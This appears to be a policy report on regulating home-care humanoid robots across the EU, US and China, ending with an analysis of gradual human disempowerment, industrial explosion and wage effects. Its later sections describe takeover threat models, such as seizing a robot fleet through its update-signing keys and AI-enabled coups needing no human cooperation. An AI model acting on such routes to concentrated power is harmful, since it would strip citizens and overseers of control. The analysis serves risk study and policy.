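The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was supposed to add further requirements for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "Digital Omnibus", postponed these and changed how they apply to machinery. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* is more cautious, because the effect depends on legal acts the Commission has yet to adopt.

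The table combines the timetable in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) with the dates for machinery and liability.

| EU rule | Applies from | What it means for the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 | Limits how it may influence its owner |
| AI Act duty to disclose | 2 August 2026 | Its owner must know that she is dealing with AI |
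| Product Liability Directive | Products reaching the market after 9 December 2026 | Easier claims after an injury, including for faulty software |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | New design requirements, if the robot counts as machinery |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Extra duties if it infers her mood from her face or voice |
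| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Extra duties if its AI is high-risk |

The company could avoid some of the later duties by selling early. Under the Omnibus, once one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the company can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A robot with emotion recognition that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting them.

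### What the ISO standards cover

A technical standard binds a company only if a law or a contract adopts it. In the EU, a company that follows a standard on the Commission's official list is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but it can meet them in another way. A hospital can require a standard in its purchase contract. An American court may treat compliance as evidence that a company was careful, though rarely as a complete defence.

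| Standard | What it covers | Fit with a home-care humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, including ones that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people | The closest fit, but older than today's AI models |
| ISO 10218 (revised 2025) | Industrial robots and the installations around them | Poor, since it does not cover homes |
| ISO 25785-1 (in development) | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including robots with legs | Deals with falling, but not in homes |

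Neither standard properly covers a legged home robot. ISO 13482, the standard for home robots, dates from when hardly any of them had legs, and the standard for robots that can fall over is for industrial sites. China has adopted ISO 13482 as a national standard, but compliance is voluntary.

A company must assess the risks even when there are no official standards to follow. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises manufacturers to work from current technical standards and the state of the science until official standards appear. This is harder for a small company than following a list, and the company can't be sure it did enough, because a regulator or a court may later disagree.

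### Sale: the American import restrictions

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" for security reasons. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, so the decision effectively bans imports of new models. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) cites a group of government agencies' judgment that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or take control of the robots remotely, and that dependence on foreign factories could disrupt the economy.

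The ban covers autonomous mobile robots as well as humanoids and four-legged robots, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, so replacing the humanoid's legs with wheels would probably not exempt it. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, notes in *FCC issues ban on foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters* that a device has to meet every condition in the definition, including the ability to move on land. A fixed tabletop companion like ElliQ should therefore be exempt.

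The ban applies based on where a robot is made, so it also covers robots that an American company builds in Asia. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* nevertheless describes the rule as widely understood to target China.

An FCC fact sheet (2026) lists large exceptions. People can keep using robots they own, shops can keep importing and selling models that are already authorised, and the federal government can buy any model. The Department of War can also approve new models. Ganglani (2026), in *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*, reports that approval requires a security review and a commitment to move production to the United States.

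If the Chinese company got its authorisation in June 2026, it can keep selling that model, but it would need the department's approval to sell a safer new one, such as a robot with a stop button that the owner can reach. The ban therefore favours older designs, even though newer robots tend to be safer.

Ganglani reports that IDC projects American revenue from humanoids will be 58% lower in 2030 than it would have been without the restrictions. The projected reduction for household cleaning robots is only 18%, because many authorised models already exist. IDC also projects more than $6 billion in lost revenue, which Koetsier (2026), in *FCC Robot Ban Cuts US Humanoid Robot Revenue 58%*, describes as the loss for American robotics as a whole between 2026 and 2030.

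Ganglani adds that the sector's annual growth would fall from 13% to 9%. These figures must describe a wider market than humanoids, as Koetsier's account suggests, because four years of growth at 9% instead of 13% would leave revenue only about 13% lower. All of these numbers come from one company's model. Lost sales are also a poor measure of what buyers lose, since someone who cannot buy a humanoid that barely works has not lost much.

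The security concern is reasonable for a machine that carries cameras into bedrooms. But the country where a robot is made is a poor guide to whether it encrypts its video or keeps outsiders from taking control, and an American-made robot could do neither. Testing the security of every robot, wherever it was made, would address spying more directly. It would not reduce dependence on foreign factories, which would require new factories or more varied suppliers.

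Once a robot gets past the FCC, it needs no general safety approval before sale in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration would become involved if the company made medical claims about it. Otherwise, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if the robot proves dangerous. An American litigator writing on the legal site Mondaq concludes that the country has no coherent framework for home humanoids, because its rules date from the era of robot vacuum cleaners and factory arms.

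### Daily use: conversation, sales and recordings

The robot is now in the woman's living room. As in the earlier example, it earns commission and recommends the $180 massager on an evening when her daughter has not phoned.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. *Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But both bans apply only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Buying one unnecessary massager probably isn't significant harm, though a year of such purchases that emptied her savings might be. The second ban lists age but not loneliness, so a regulator might have to show that the software exploited a vulnerability connected with her age.

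Other laws have lower thresholds than the AI Act's bans. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice outside the bans can still break data-protection law. EU consumer law prohibits aggressive selling, including through undue influence, whether a robot or a person makes the sales pitch.

The Omnibus may have weakened the AI Act's bans for some robots. For high-risk AI in machinery, the amended Act lists the few articles that still apply, and Articles 5 and 50 are not among them. The AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation don't include them either. Read literally, these provisions would exempt a robot from the ban on manipulation if the same high-risk system both kept its owner safe and talked to her, though a separate chat system would still be subject to the ban.

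The EU probably did not intend this, since it promises a consistent level of protection in the Omnibus, and a court might well reject the literal reading. The classification that triggers the exemption does not apply until August 2028, which leaves time to correct the wording. The Commission could settle the matter sooner with one sentence of guidance.

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The duty does little for someone who can see that she is talking to a robot. She is less likely to mistake the robot for a person than to assume she is alone with it when a remote operator has taken over. Article 50 does not cover that case, although data-protection law requires the company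 to tell her who receives her data.

In the United States, the rules most relevant to social robots are state laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems with a natural-language interface that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts simple voice assistants but not robots, so it probably covers a humanoid that remembers past conversations, though it would not cover one that only takes orders.

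The operator must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. It must also remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Someone who suffers harm from a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law that requires regular reminders for adults too. Neither law would stop the robot from recommending the massager, but California's and New York's general consumer laws might if the company hid its commission.

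China's rules on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft went much further than the American laws. It covered products and services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public through text, images, sound or video. That definition doesn't require a screen, so it would include a robot that chats to keep someone company, but probably not one that only announces when a chore is done.

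The draft barred providers from using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, obstructing users who wanted to leave, or making the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required them to help older users name an emergency contact and barred them from imitating an older user's relatives. These clauses fit the risks of companion robots unusually well, although a company's design goal would be difficult to prove. Chinese regulators often revise drafts after consultation, so the company would have to check each clause against the final text. The rules cover how the robot interacts with users, so they would not address physical hazards such as an unsafe grip.

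Recording also raises a consent problem when someone visits the robot's owner. According to the Mondaq article, Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The owner may have signed a consent form, but a visiting neighbour has not, and a robot that must recognise faces to work cannot easily get written consent before scanning a visitor's face.

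### When an update changes the robot

If a company updates a robot six months after selling it so that it helps its owner up more quickly, the European assessment will have covered only the slower version.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" can trigger a new assessment. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to need new protective measures. An update that the manufacturer planned from the start would not qualify, even if it greatly changed the robot's behaviour. The manufacturer's first risk assessment has to cover foreseeable changes due to learning, but nobody can foresee everything that a new version of a large AI model will do.

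Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that a dealer who makes a robot more dangerous by installing unapproved software takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a full assessment. So the rules treat an outsider's change more strictly than the manufacturer's own, although both could injure the owner in the same way.

American medical-device law is a better model. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes to a device's software, including how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. The robot company's plan could allow updates to how the robot talks or plans errands, but require new tests for any change to its grip, its speed near people or the way it helps someone stand. An outside assessor would see the results of those tests before the update reached anyone's home.

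The American import restrictions may leave foreign robots without security updates. Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, reports that foreign robots with existing authorisation can receive these updates until 2029. Ganglani puts the date at 1 January 2029 at the earliest. Such a robot bought in December 2026 therefore has about two years of assured updates, while EU law will normally require at least five years of security support for connected products from December 2027.

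The chipmaker Intel has needed a one-year waiver to keep updating and maintaining some of its robots, but a family is unlikely to apply for one. If the FCC lets the exemption lapse, nobody could lawfully fix security flaws in people's robots, even though the rule is meant to prevent hacking.

### When someone gets hurt

The update contains a mistake. The robot lets go too early, and its owner falls and breaks her hip.

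In the EU, a robot owner's legal position depends on when her robot reached the market. The new Product Liability Directive, once national law has put it into effect, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers responsible for defects in updates they control, and for failing to supply updates that safety requires. For earlier robots, the 1985 directive still applies, and the company can argue that a defect introduced by a later update did not exist when it sold the robot.

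Under the new directive she still has to prove that the robot was defective and caused her injury, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and if one refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused her injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The companies can rebut these presumptions.

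She also doesn't have to work out how the companies in the supply chain should divide responsibility. She can sue the manufacturer, the importer, or the supplier of the AI model if the model was defective. If several of them are liable for damages of €80,000, she can collect the full amount from the importer, which can then seek the others' shares from them. This is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have to sue a manufacturer abroad.

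The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. It does not cover purely financial losses, so she could not use it to recover the price of the massager.

In the United States, someone injured by a robot would rely on state law. The Mondaq article describes three kinds of claim, which fit robots poorly. A manufacturing defect claim suits a broken sensor, but finding out whose part failed may take expensive forensic work. A design defect claim has to identify a design, which is difficult if the robot has kept changing since it was sold. The easiest claim may be that the company failed to warn the injured person of the robot's limits.

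Warnings matter especially for robots that depend on remote operators. The company 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO. According to the Mondaq article, it works by itself only 60–70% of the time. For the rest, an operator in California with a headset can see into the buyer's home. If an operator was moving the arm when the woman fell, the operator's employer might be liable for negligence, but she would first have to learn that a person was in control.

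American courts have begun to apply product-liability law to chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed. The parties later settled, so the case ended without a final ruling on how far such claims can go.

Insurance may not cover all the harm a robot causes. According to the Mondaq article, a homeowner's policy would probably cover a visitor's injury but not a claim that the robot illegally recorded the visitor. A manufacturer's policy may not account for a product that changes after the sale, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. A buyer could ask the dealer for written proof of insurance, including cover for software faults and remote operation.

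China's Civil Code lets an injured person claim from either the producer or the seller, who can then settle the cost between them. If a defect is found after the sale, both must take steps such as warning customers or recalling the product. As in the other two markets, knowing which software version was running and who was controlling the robot would help the injured person. The Machinery Regulation requires logs of safety software updates to be kept for five years, but for regulators rather than injured people. A sales contract could give the owner a right to a copy of the logs.

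### Incidents that nobody adds up

Companies already have to report some safety problems. American law requires them to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. EU product-safety law similarly requires them to report serious accidents involving consumer products, and since September 2026 manufacturers have also had to report severe cybersecurity incidents. The AI requirements due in the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 should extend reporting to serious incidents involving high-risk AI.

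None of this produces a shared record of what goes wrong with robots. The reports go to different authorities, often confidentially, and usually leave out near misses. Under the Machinery Regulation, EU countries supply data on accidents and serious "close calls", but only every five years and for certain categories of machine.

Suppose six companies each have 1,500 robots in use, all with the same wrist motor, which fails dangerously once a year for every 3,000 robots. Each company can expect one failure every two years and may blame the first on bad luck. Together, the six companies have 9,000 robots and can expect about three failures a year, enough for someone to notice that the motor is the problem.

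A useful report would be short and would not need video from inside people's homes. It would list the robot's model, its software version and its task, and record whether a remote operator was in control, whether anyone pressed the stop button, and what happened next. Companies would also have to report how many hours their robots worked, because ten falls in a thousand hours are far more worrying than ten in a million.

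Companies will worry that their incident reports help competitors and lawyers. Makers of automated cars had the same worry, but since 2021 the American road-safety regulator has required them to report certain crashes and has published much of the data. An honest company may look worse at first than one that misses or hides its incidents, so a robot regulator would need the power to inspect records.

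### Whether the rules are too weak or too strict

The argument for stricter rules is that the present ones trust manufacturers too much. A company can often certify its own robot, plan its own updates and decide which incidents are serious. Liability gives it a reason to be careful, but compensation comes only after someone has been hurt, and a young company with little money may close before a court orders it to pay. Several makers of companion robots have already closed, though for other reasons. Independent tests, such as those by Robocurve, have found failures that a company's own scores would not have revealed.

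In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), European manufacturing groups asked the Commission to delay cybersecurity requirements for machinery. They argued that the requirements were unclear, that standards would arrive too late, and that small companies would bear a disproportionate burden. A technology industry lobbyist quoted in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* called the Omnibus's improvements "minimal". Both industries have an interest in lighter rules, but the manufacturers' point about standards is fair, because a company cannot design to a requirement that nobody has specified.

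Outside assessments also burden small companies. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment costs €300,000. That adds €15 per robot for a company that sells 20,000 robots and €600 for one that sells 500. If the smaller company released an update every month and each needed a new assessment, it would pay €7,200 per robot each year and would probably stop sending updates, including the ones that fix dangerous faults.

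A blanket requirement to recertify could therefore make robots less safe. This is a good reason to approve change plans in advance, but not to leave everything to the manufacturer. The strictness of the check could depend on the task. A robot that folds towels could go on sale with the manufacturer's own declaration, while one that lifts people, handles hot liquids or gives out medicines would need an outside assessment.

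The American ban is the strongest example of a rule that blocks useful robots. It excludes new foreign robots, even those that have passed every safety test, unless the Department of War approves them, and it requires no safety test for domestic ones. The United States could replace it with security and safety tests open to any manufacturer. These would admit some robots that the ban excludes and keep out some that anyone in the country can now build and sell.

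## Whether replacing people at many tasks could cost humanity control

A robot that passes every safety test and complies with every law can still leave people with less influence if it does work that employers, governments or families used to need people for. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), applies this idea to society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues also published it as a peer-reviewed position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. Because the hypothesis concerns the future, the evidence for it comes mostly from history and economic models.

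### From being needed to having influence

The argument has five steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, spending, consent and company.
2. Machines become cheaper or better substitutes for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition rewards companies and states that replace people.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond to them.
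5. Losses of influence in one area cause losses in others, and people find it hard to regain what they have lost.

Governments need people for tax and defence, which gives those people influence. A government that relies on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work. Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue in OECD countries. Governments also need soldiers and police who will follow orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work, however, and when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army crushed the protest without him.

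Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as an example of what can happen when governments need their citizens less. Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth weakens democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil-rich states tend to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenues from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. A government's need for its citizens is therefore probably one of several supports for democracy, and losing that support might do less damage in countries with strong institutions.

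Competition can push people out of their roles even if nobody wants that. A care home with four assistants and a robot can charge less than one with six assistants, so an owner who would rather keep all six may have to replace two of them with a robot or close.

The effects could then reach politics and culture. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes that powerful economic actors have historically influenced governments, so an economy that stopped serving people could distort politics. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If machines did the work, customs that harmed people could spread without making a society poorer.

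The claim that people could not regain their influence is the hardest to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It adds that dependence need not lead to this, since people depend completely on electricity, for example, and still regulate the companies that supply it. Societies have also recovered from dictatorship many times, but often through strikes, as in Poland in the 1980s, or because soldiers changed sides. Neither would help much in a country where machines did the work and the fighting.

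### What robots add to software

As long as physical work needs people, the people who do it keep some influence over decisions that software makes. A court could use software to issue an eviction order, but someone still has to go to the flat and change the lock. That person can refuse, or report that the tenant depends on an oxygen machine and cannot be moved.

Robots could remove this check. A police robot would clear a square if its operator told it to, and a robot carer would not call an inspector unless its software allowed it to. Robots can also offer company in a way that a screen cannot, which might weaken the ties between people who would otherwise organise or look after each other. And they could do the construction, mining and assembly needed to produce more robots.

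### When machines build more machines

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, who are still better than robots at manual work. Robots and automated factories then build more of themselves. Finally, factories assemble products with atomic precision. They also discuss the case that the economy could eventually double in size every week, but this would depend on manufacturing technology that nobody has.

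In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes no new technology beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such AI could also operate robots. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If factories could build robot workers, owners could reinvest far more.

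To estimate the speed, Binder used tables that record what 402 American industries bought from each other in 2017, along with the equipment each industry owned. An economy that used those production methods with machines doing all the work could double its physical output roughly every year if it reinvested everything. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If half the output went to consumers, output would double every 20 months.

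The start would be slower because few automated factories exist. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production might reach tens of millions of units within a few years.

These figures show what could follow from full automation, not how likely it is, and Binder thinks current AI is not close to AGI. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the growth rate, which is more sensitive to work that machines can't do. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. But that assumes they can learn it, and a warehouse worker cannot quickly become a surgeon.

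If Binder is roughly right, a state could build and use a large arsenal with few workers or soldiers. It could also quickly outproduce its rivals. A two-year head start would give it four times their production if output doubled every year, or about 2.3 times if output doubled every 20 months. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian countries might have an advantage in the race to expand production, and could win it after losing the race to AGI.

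Workers could have unusual bargaining power just before this happened. Binder expects investors to compete for construction workers and machinery during the build-out, so more people might work in factories for a few years. That would be a good time for workers to demand lasting rights, such as a share in the new industry.

### Why full automation would cap wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. An employer will not keep paying someone more than it would cost to have machines do the same work. In the long run, therefore:

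wage ≤ A × C

C is the computing power needed to replicate an hour of the person's work, and A is what one unit of computing power could earn elsewhere. For physical work, Restrepo counts computing power and energy together. A rough calculation can use a robot's purchase price as an estimate of its cost.

Suppose a humanoid costs $29,600, the average revenue per robot in the first half of 2026, and lasts 18,000 working hours. It then costs about $1.64 an hour. If it needs two hours to do what a person does in one, replacing an hour of human work costs about $3.30. A metric proposed by the robot maker AgiBot makes a similar correction for slow robots. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* reports that the metric multiplies a robot's autonomous hours by its output relative to a benchmark for the task.

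Electricity adds little to the cost of a robot's work, which depends much more on supervision and how long the robot lasts. According to the technology newsletter Second Thoughts, a human-sized robot gives off about twice as much heat as a person, or roughly 200 watts. Two hours at that power cost 6 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Assumptions, with two robot hours for each human hour | Cost of replacing one human hour |
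| --- | --- |
| A $29,600 robot that lasts 18,000 hours | $3.30 |
| The same robot, plus one supervisor on $20 an hour for every ten robots | $7.30 |
| A $29,600 robot that lasts 3,000 hours | $19.70 |
| A $320,000 robot that lasts 18,000 hours | $35.60 |

The 18,000-hour lifetime is an assumption, equal to just over two years of non-stop work. Newsbeast's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που περπάτησε 679 χιλιόμετρα σε 13 ημέρες* describes an endurance test in which Figure AI's newest humanoid walked on a treadmill for 13 days. That is 312 hours, under 2% of the assumed lifetime, and walking on a treadmill is easier than real work.

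Current prices are also far above $3.30. RethinkX, a pro-automation think tank, puts robot rental at roughly $10 to $30 an hour, or $20 to $60 for an hour's worth of human work if the robot works at half speed. Meyers (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Getting Cheaper*, expects the infrastructure for running a fleet to matter more to companies than the price of the robots. The $3.30 cap therefore describes a future with cheap, durable robots that can do the whole job.

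Even then, workers might not be poorer. Cheap robot labour makes goods cheaper, so $3.30 would buy more than it does now. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages there. In an efficient economy, moving them could not raise total output, so they must already have been producing and earning at least that much outside the zone.

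The argument is about workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. Restrepo also acknowledges that it fails if other resources are scarce, because automated factories could outbid the zone for land and energy. He replies that wages and income from land together would still rise, but that rise would help landowners more than tenants. He also replies that AI could expand the supply of land and energy.

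Workers would still lose bargaining power. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income cannot exceed H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and Q is the total computing power of machines. This limit falls towards zero as Q grows. When Q is 99 times H, workers receive at most 1% of income, and a general strike would hardly reduce output.

His own figures suggest that this point is a long way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Capacity would have to grow by a factor of 8,000 to 8 million to match eight billion brains. But the capacity estimate dates from 2023, and companies have added a great deal since.

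How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If machines are scarce, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually to other tasks. If machines are plentiful and only the software is missing, a breakthrough could cut some wages at once. Robots could produce either pattern, because factories need time to build them but a software update can give existing robots a new skill overnight.

### Whether comparative advantage protects workers

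A common reply is that people will still have work because machines will always have something better to do. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in which AI is to people as people are to ants. Even then, comparative advantage might make trade between AI and people useful, because any time AI spent on people's jobs would be taken from more valuable work.

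Suppose a robot brings in $20 an hour in a chip factory and needs two hours to do one hour of a care assistant's work. Using it in the care home for that work would mean giving up $40 of factory earnings, so the home would keep its human assistant at any wage up to $40 an hour, even though the robot could do her job.

But a robot that costs $1.64 an hour and earns $20 is very profitable, so companies will build more of them. As they do, an extra robot hour becomes less valuable, and its price falls towards $1.64. The most the home would pay a person then falls towards $3.30. She may still have work, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee her a living wage or make her employer need her. Her wage stays high only if something keeps robots scarce, such as a shortage of energy or a legal limit.

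Restrepo makes a related point about trade between countries. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger one can produce both goods and set their relative price. An economy full of machines would be like the larger country.

### Who controls the fleet

People could also lose control much earlier, while employers still need most of them. Whoever controls the updates for a fleet controls many robots at once. A small group could use that control to take power, even if no AI sought power for itself.

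Central control of robots already exists on a small scale. ITC.ua's *This robot operates autonomously and continuously* describes a cloud system from the robot maker UBTech that assigns tasks to dozens of humanoid robots at a Zeekr car factory. If a supplier had 500,000 robots in homes, hospitals and police stations, a few employees might hold the keys used to sign the robots' software updates. One of them could misuse the keys, a thief could steal them, or a government could order the company to hand them over.

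Someone who wants to seize power with human soldiers has to persuade thousands of people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this need for human cooperation. Making robots corrigible doesn't solve this problem, because a robot that accepts every correction from whoever controls it is safe only if the right people control it.

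Today's robots would make poor soldiers. UBTech's Walker S2, for example, can walk for two hours before it needs a new battery. A threat to switch robots off seems more realistic than an attack by them. If a country relied on one supplier's robots to lift patients and deliver food, the supplier, or a government with power over it, could demand concessions without hurting anyone directly. This power would grow as the country came to depend on the robots more, even if they never became good enough to fight.

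### Slow hardware and slow adoption

Second Thoughts gives many reasons to doubt that robots will soon replace people at most physical work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but they do not withstand heavy use. Robots also overheat, and they have much less training data than chatbots, which learned from a large share of everything people have written. A demonstration video may show the only success in 100 attempts.

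In Reuters' *Founder of Chinese startup Spirit AI says robot brains set for 2027*, Gao Yang of Spirit AI expects a breakthrough in robot software as early as mid-2027 but says robots could take at least eight years to enter homes. His company's robots succeed at 90% of simple tasks in tidy living rooms but struggle to unscrew bottle caps. Robots are further along in factories, where the battery maker CATL uses Galbot's S1 to pick and move materials. TechRepublic's *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* reports that the eight-hour figure comes from a laboratory test at an average of 60% speed.

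Binder thinks control, rather than hardware, has held robots back. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have also performed surgery with them. This shows that simple hands can do skilled work under good control, but not that they can do it cheaply or for thousands of hours. Binder's cost estimates depend on both.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions can change, much as electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. They also expect more of people's work to consist of directing and supervising AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue uninterrupted,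 when societies often obstruct it.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the industrial explosion by only a few years, because an AI that can do any job would arrive more like a skilled worker than like the car, which needed new roads. His argument is convincing if such an AI exists, but today's robots still need a lot of installation and supervision, so the comparison with electricity fits them better.

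Slow adoption gives societies time to respond, but it doesn't remove the pressure to replace people, and it could make the change harder to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline so subtly that nobody detects it before people have given up their authority. The supervisory jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would preserve human influence only if supervisors could understand the machines' proposals and, in practice, reject them.

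### Human company, votes and property

Many people will want a human nurse, teacher or musician, however capable robots become. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could compensate for a missing "human touch", and asks whether parents would refuse a superhuman medical team for a sick child. Most parents probably would not. But people still watch human chess players, although computers play far better, because human effort is part of what they want to see.

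Restrepo's result about wages depends on his assumption that machines can replicate all work at some finite cost. If people instead always spent a tenth of their income on services that only another person could provide, labour's share of income could never fall below a tenth, however many machines there were. Nobody knows whether the assumption holds for company and care, and even the large Australian trial of the robot Paro did not compare it with a human visitor.

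Demand for human presence would protect people's incomes more than it would protect their influence. Musicians and companions could become well paid in a rich automated economy, and a government might then tax them and so have a reason to listen to them. But going on strike would give them little leverage, because power stations and police robots would keep working.

Voting and property are stronger protections because neither legally depends on work. Retired people have much political influence in most democracies, and shareholders receive dividends without working for the company. Citizens who own a large public fund could likewise live on its income.

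Kulveit and colleagues would reply that rights need someone to enforce them. Courts and elections work partly because officials, police and soldiers carry out their decisions, and many of them would refuse to serve a government that cancelled an election. Retired people also live among workers on whom the state depends. Nobody has tried running a democracy in which the state needs hardly anyone. Still, governments have a good reason to respect property even when they do not need its owners, because seizing it frightens other investors. Voting and property rights would probably last for some time, and citizens could use that time to strengthen them.

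*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that these scenarios still rely on AI that does not do what people want, and rates them as much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. If AI systems served people faithfully, citizens could use them to spot a loss of influence and organise against it. This is a good reason to make honest AI available to everyone. But an owner can still use a faithful robot against other people, and honest advice alone cannot stop care homes from competing on price.

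### Measuring how much society still needs people

Economists already publish labour's share of income. Governments could also track what share of public revenue comes from wages, how many hours of hospital and police work people do, and how many people would have to cooperate to keep a city's water running. Kulveit and colleagues want research on the thresholds beyond which lost influence is hard to restore, and on how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests repeated measurements but says that even military researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

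Researchers have tried one indicator on chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. It also explains why employment figures could miss a decline in human influence. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone long before machines compete by themselves. If the work of these teams no longer reflects what people value, human influence could decline without anyone losing a job.

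### Keeping decisions with people

A law could require a person to decide before an essential service cuts off someone's heating, restrains a patient or uses force. Since 2018, EU data-protection law has given people a related right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

Such rules have a poor record. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. A right to decide is useful only if the person has time, information and permission to say no. Airports test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A hospital could run a similar test by inserting 50 wrong recommendations into a month's work, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from acting on them. If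 supervisors caught only five, the hospital would know that their decisions were mostly a formality.

### Dividing control and practising without robots

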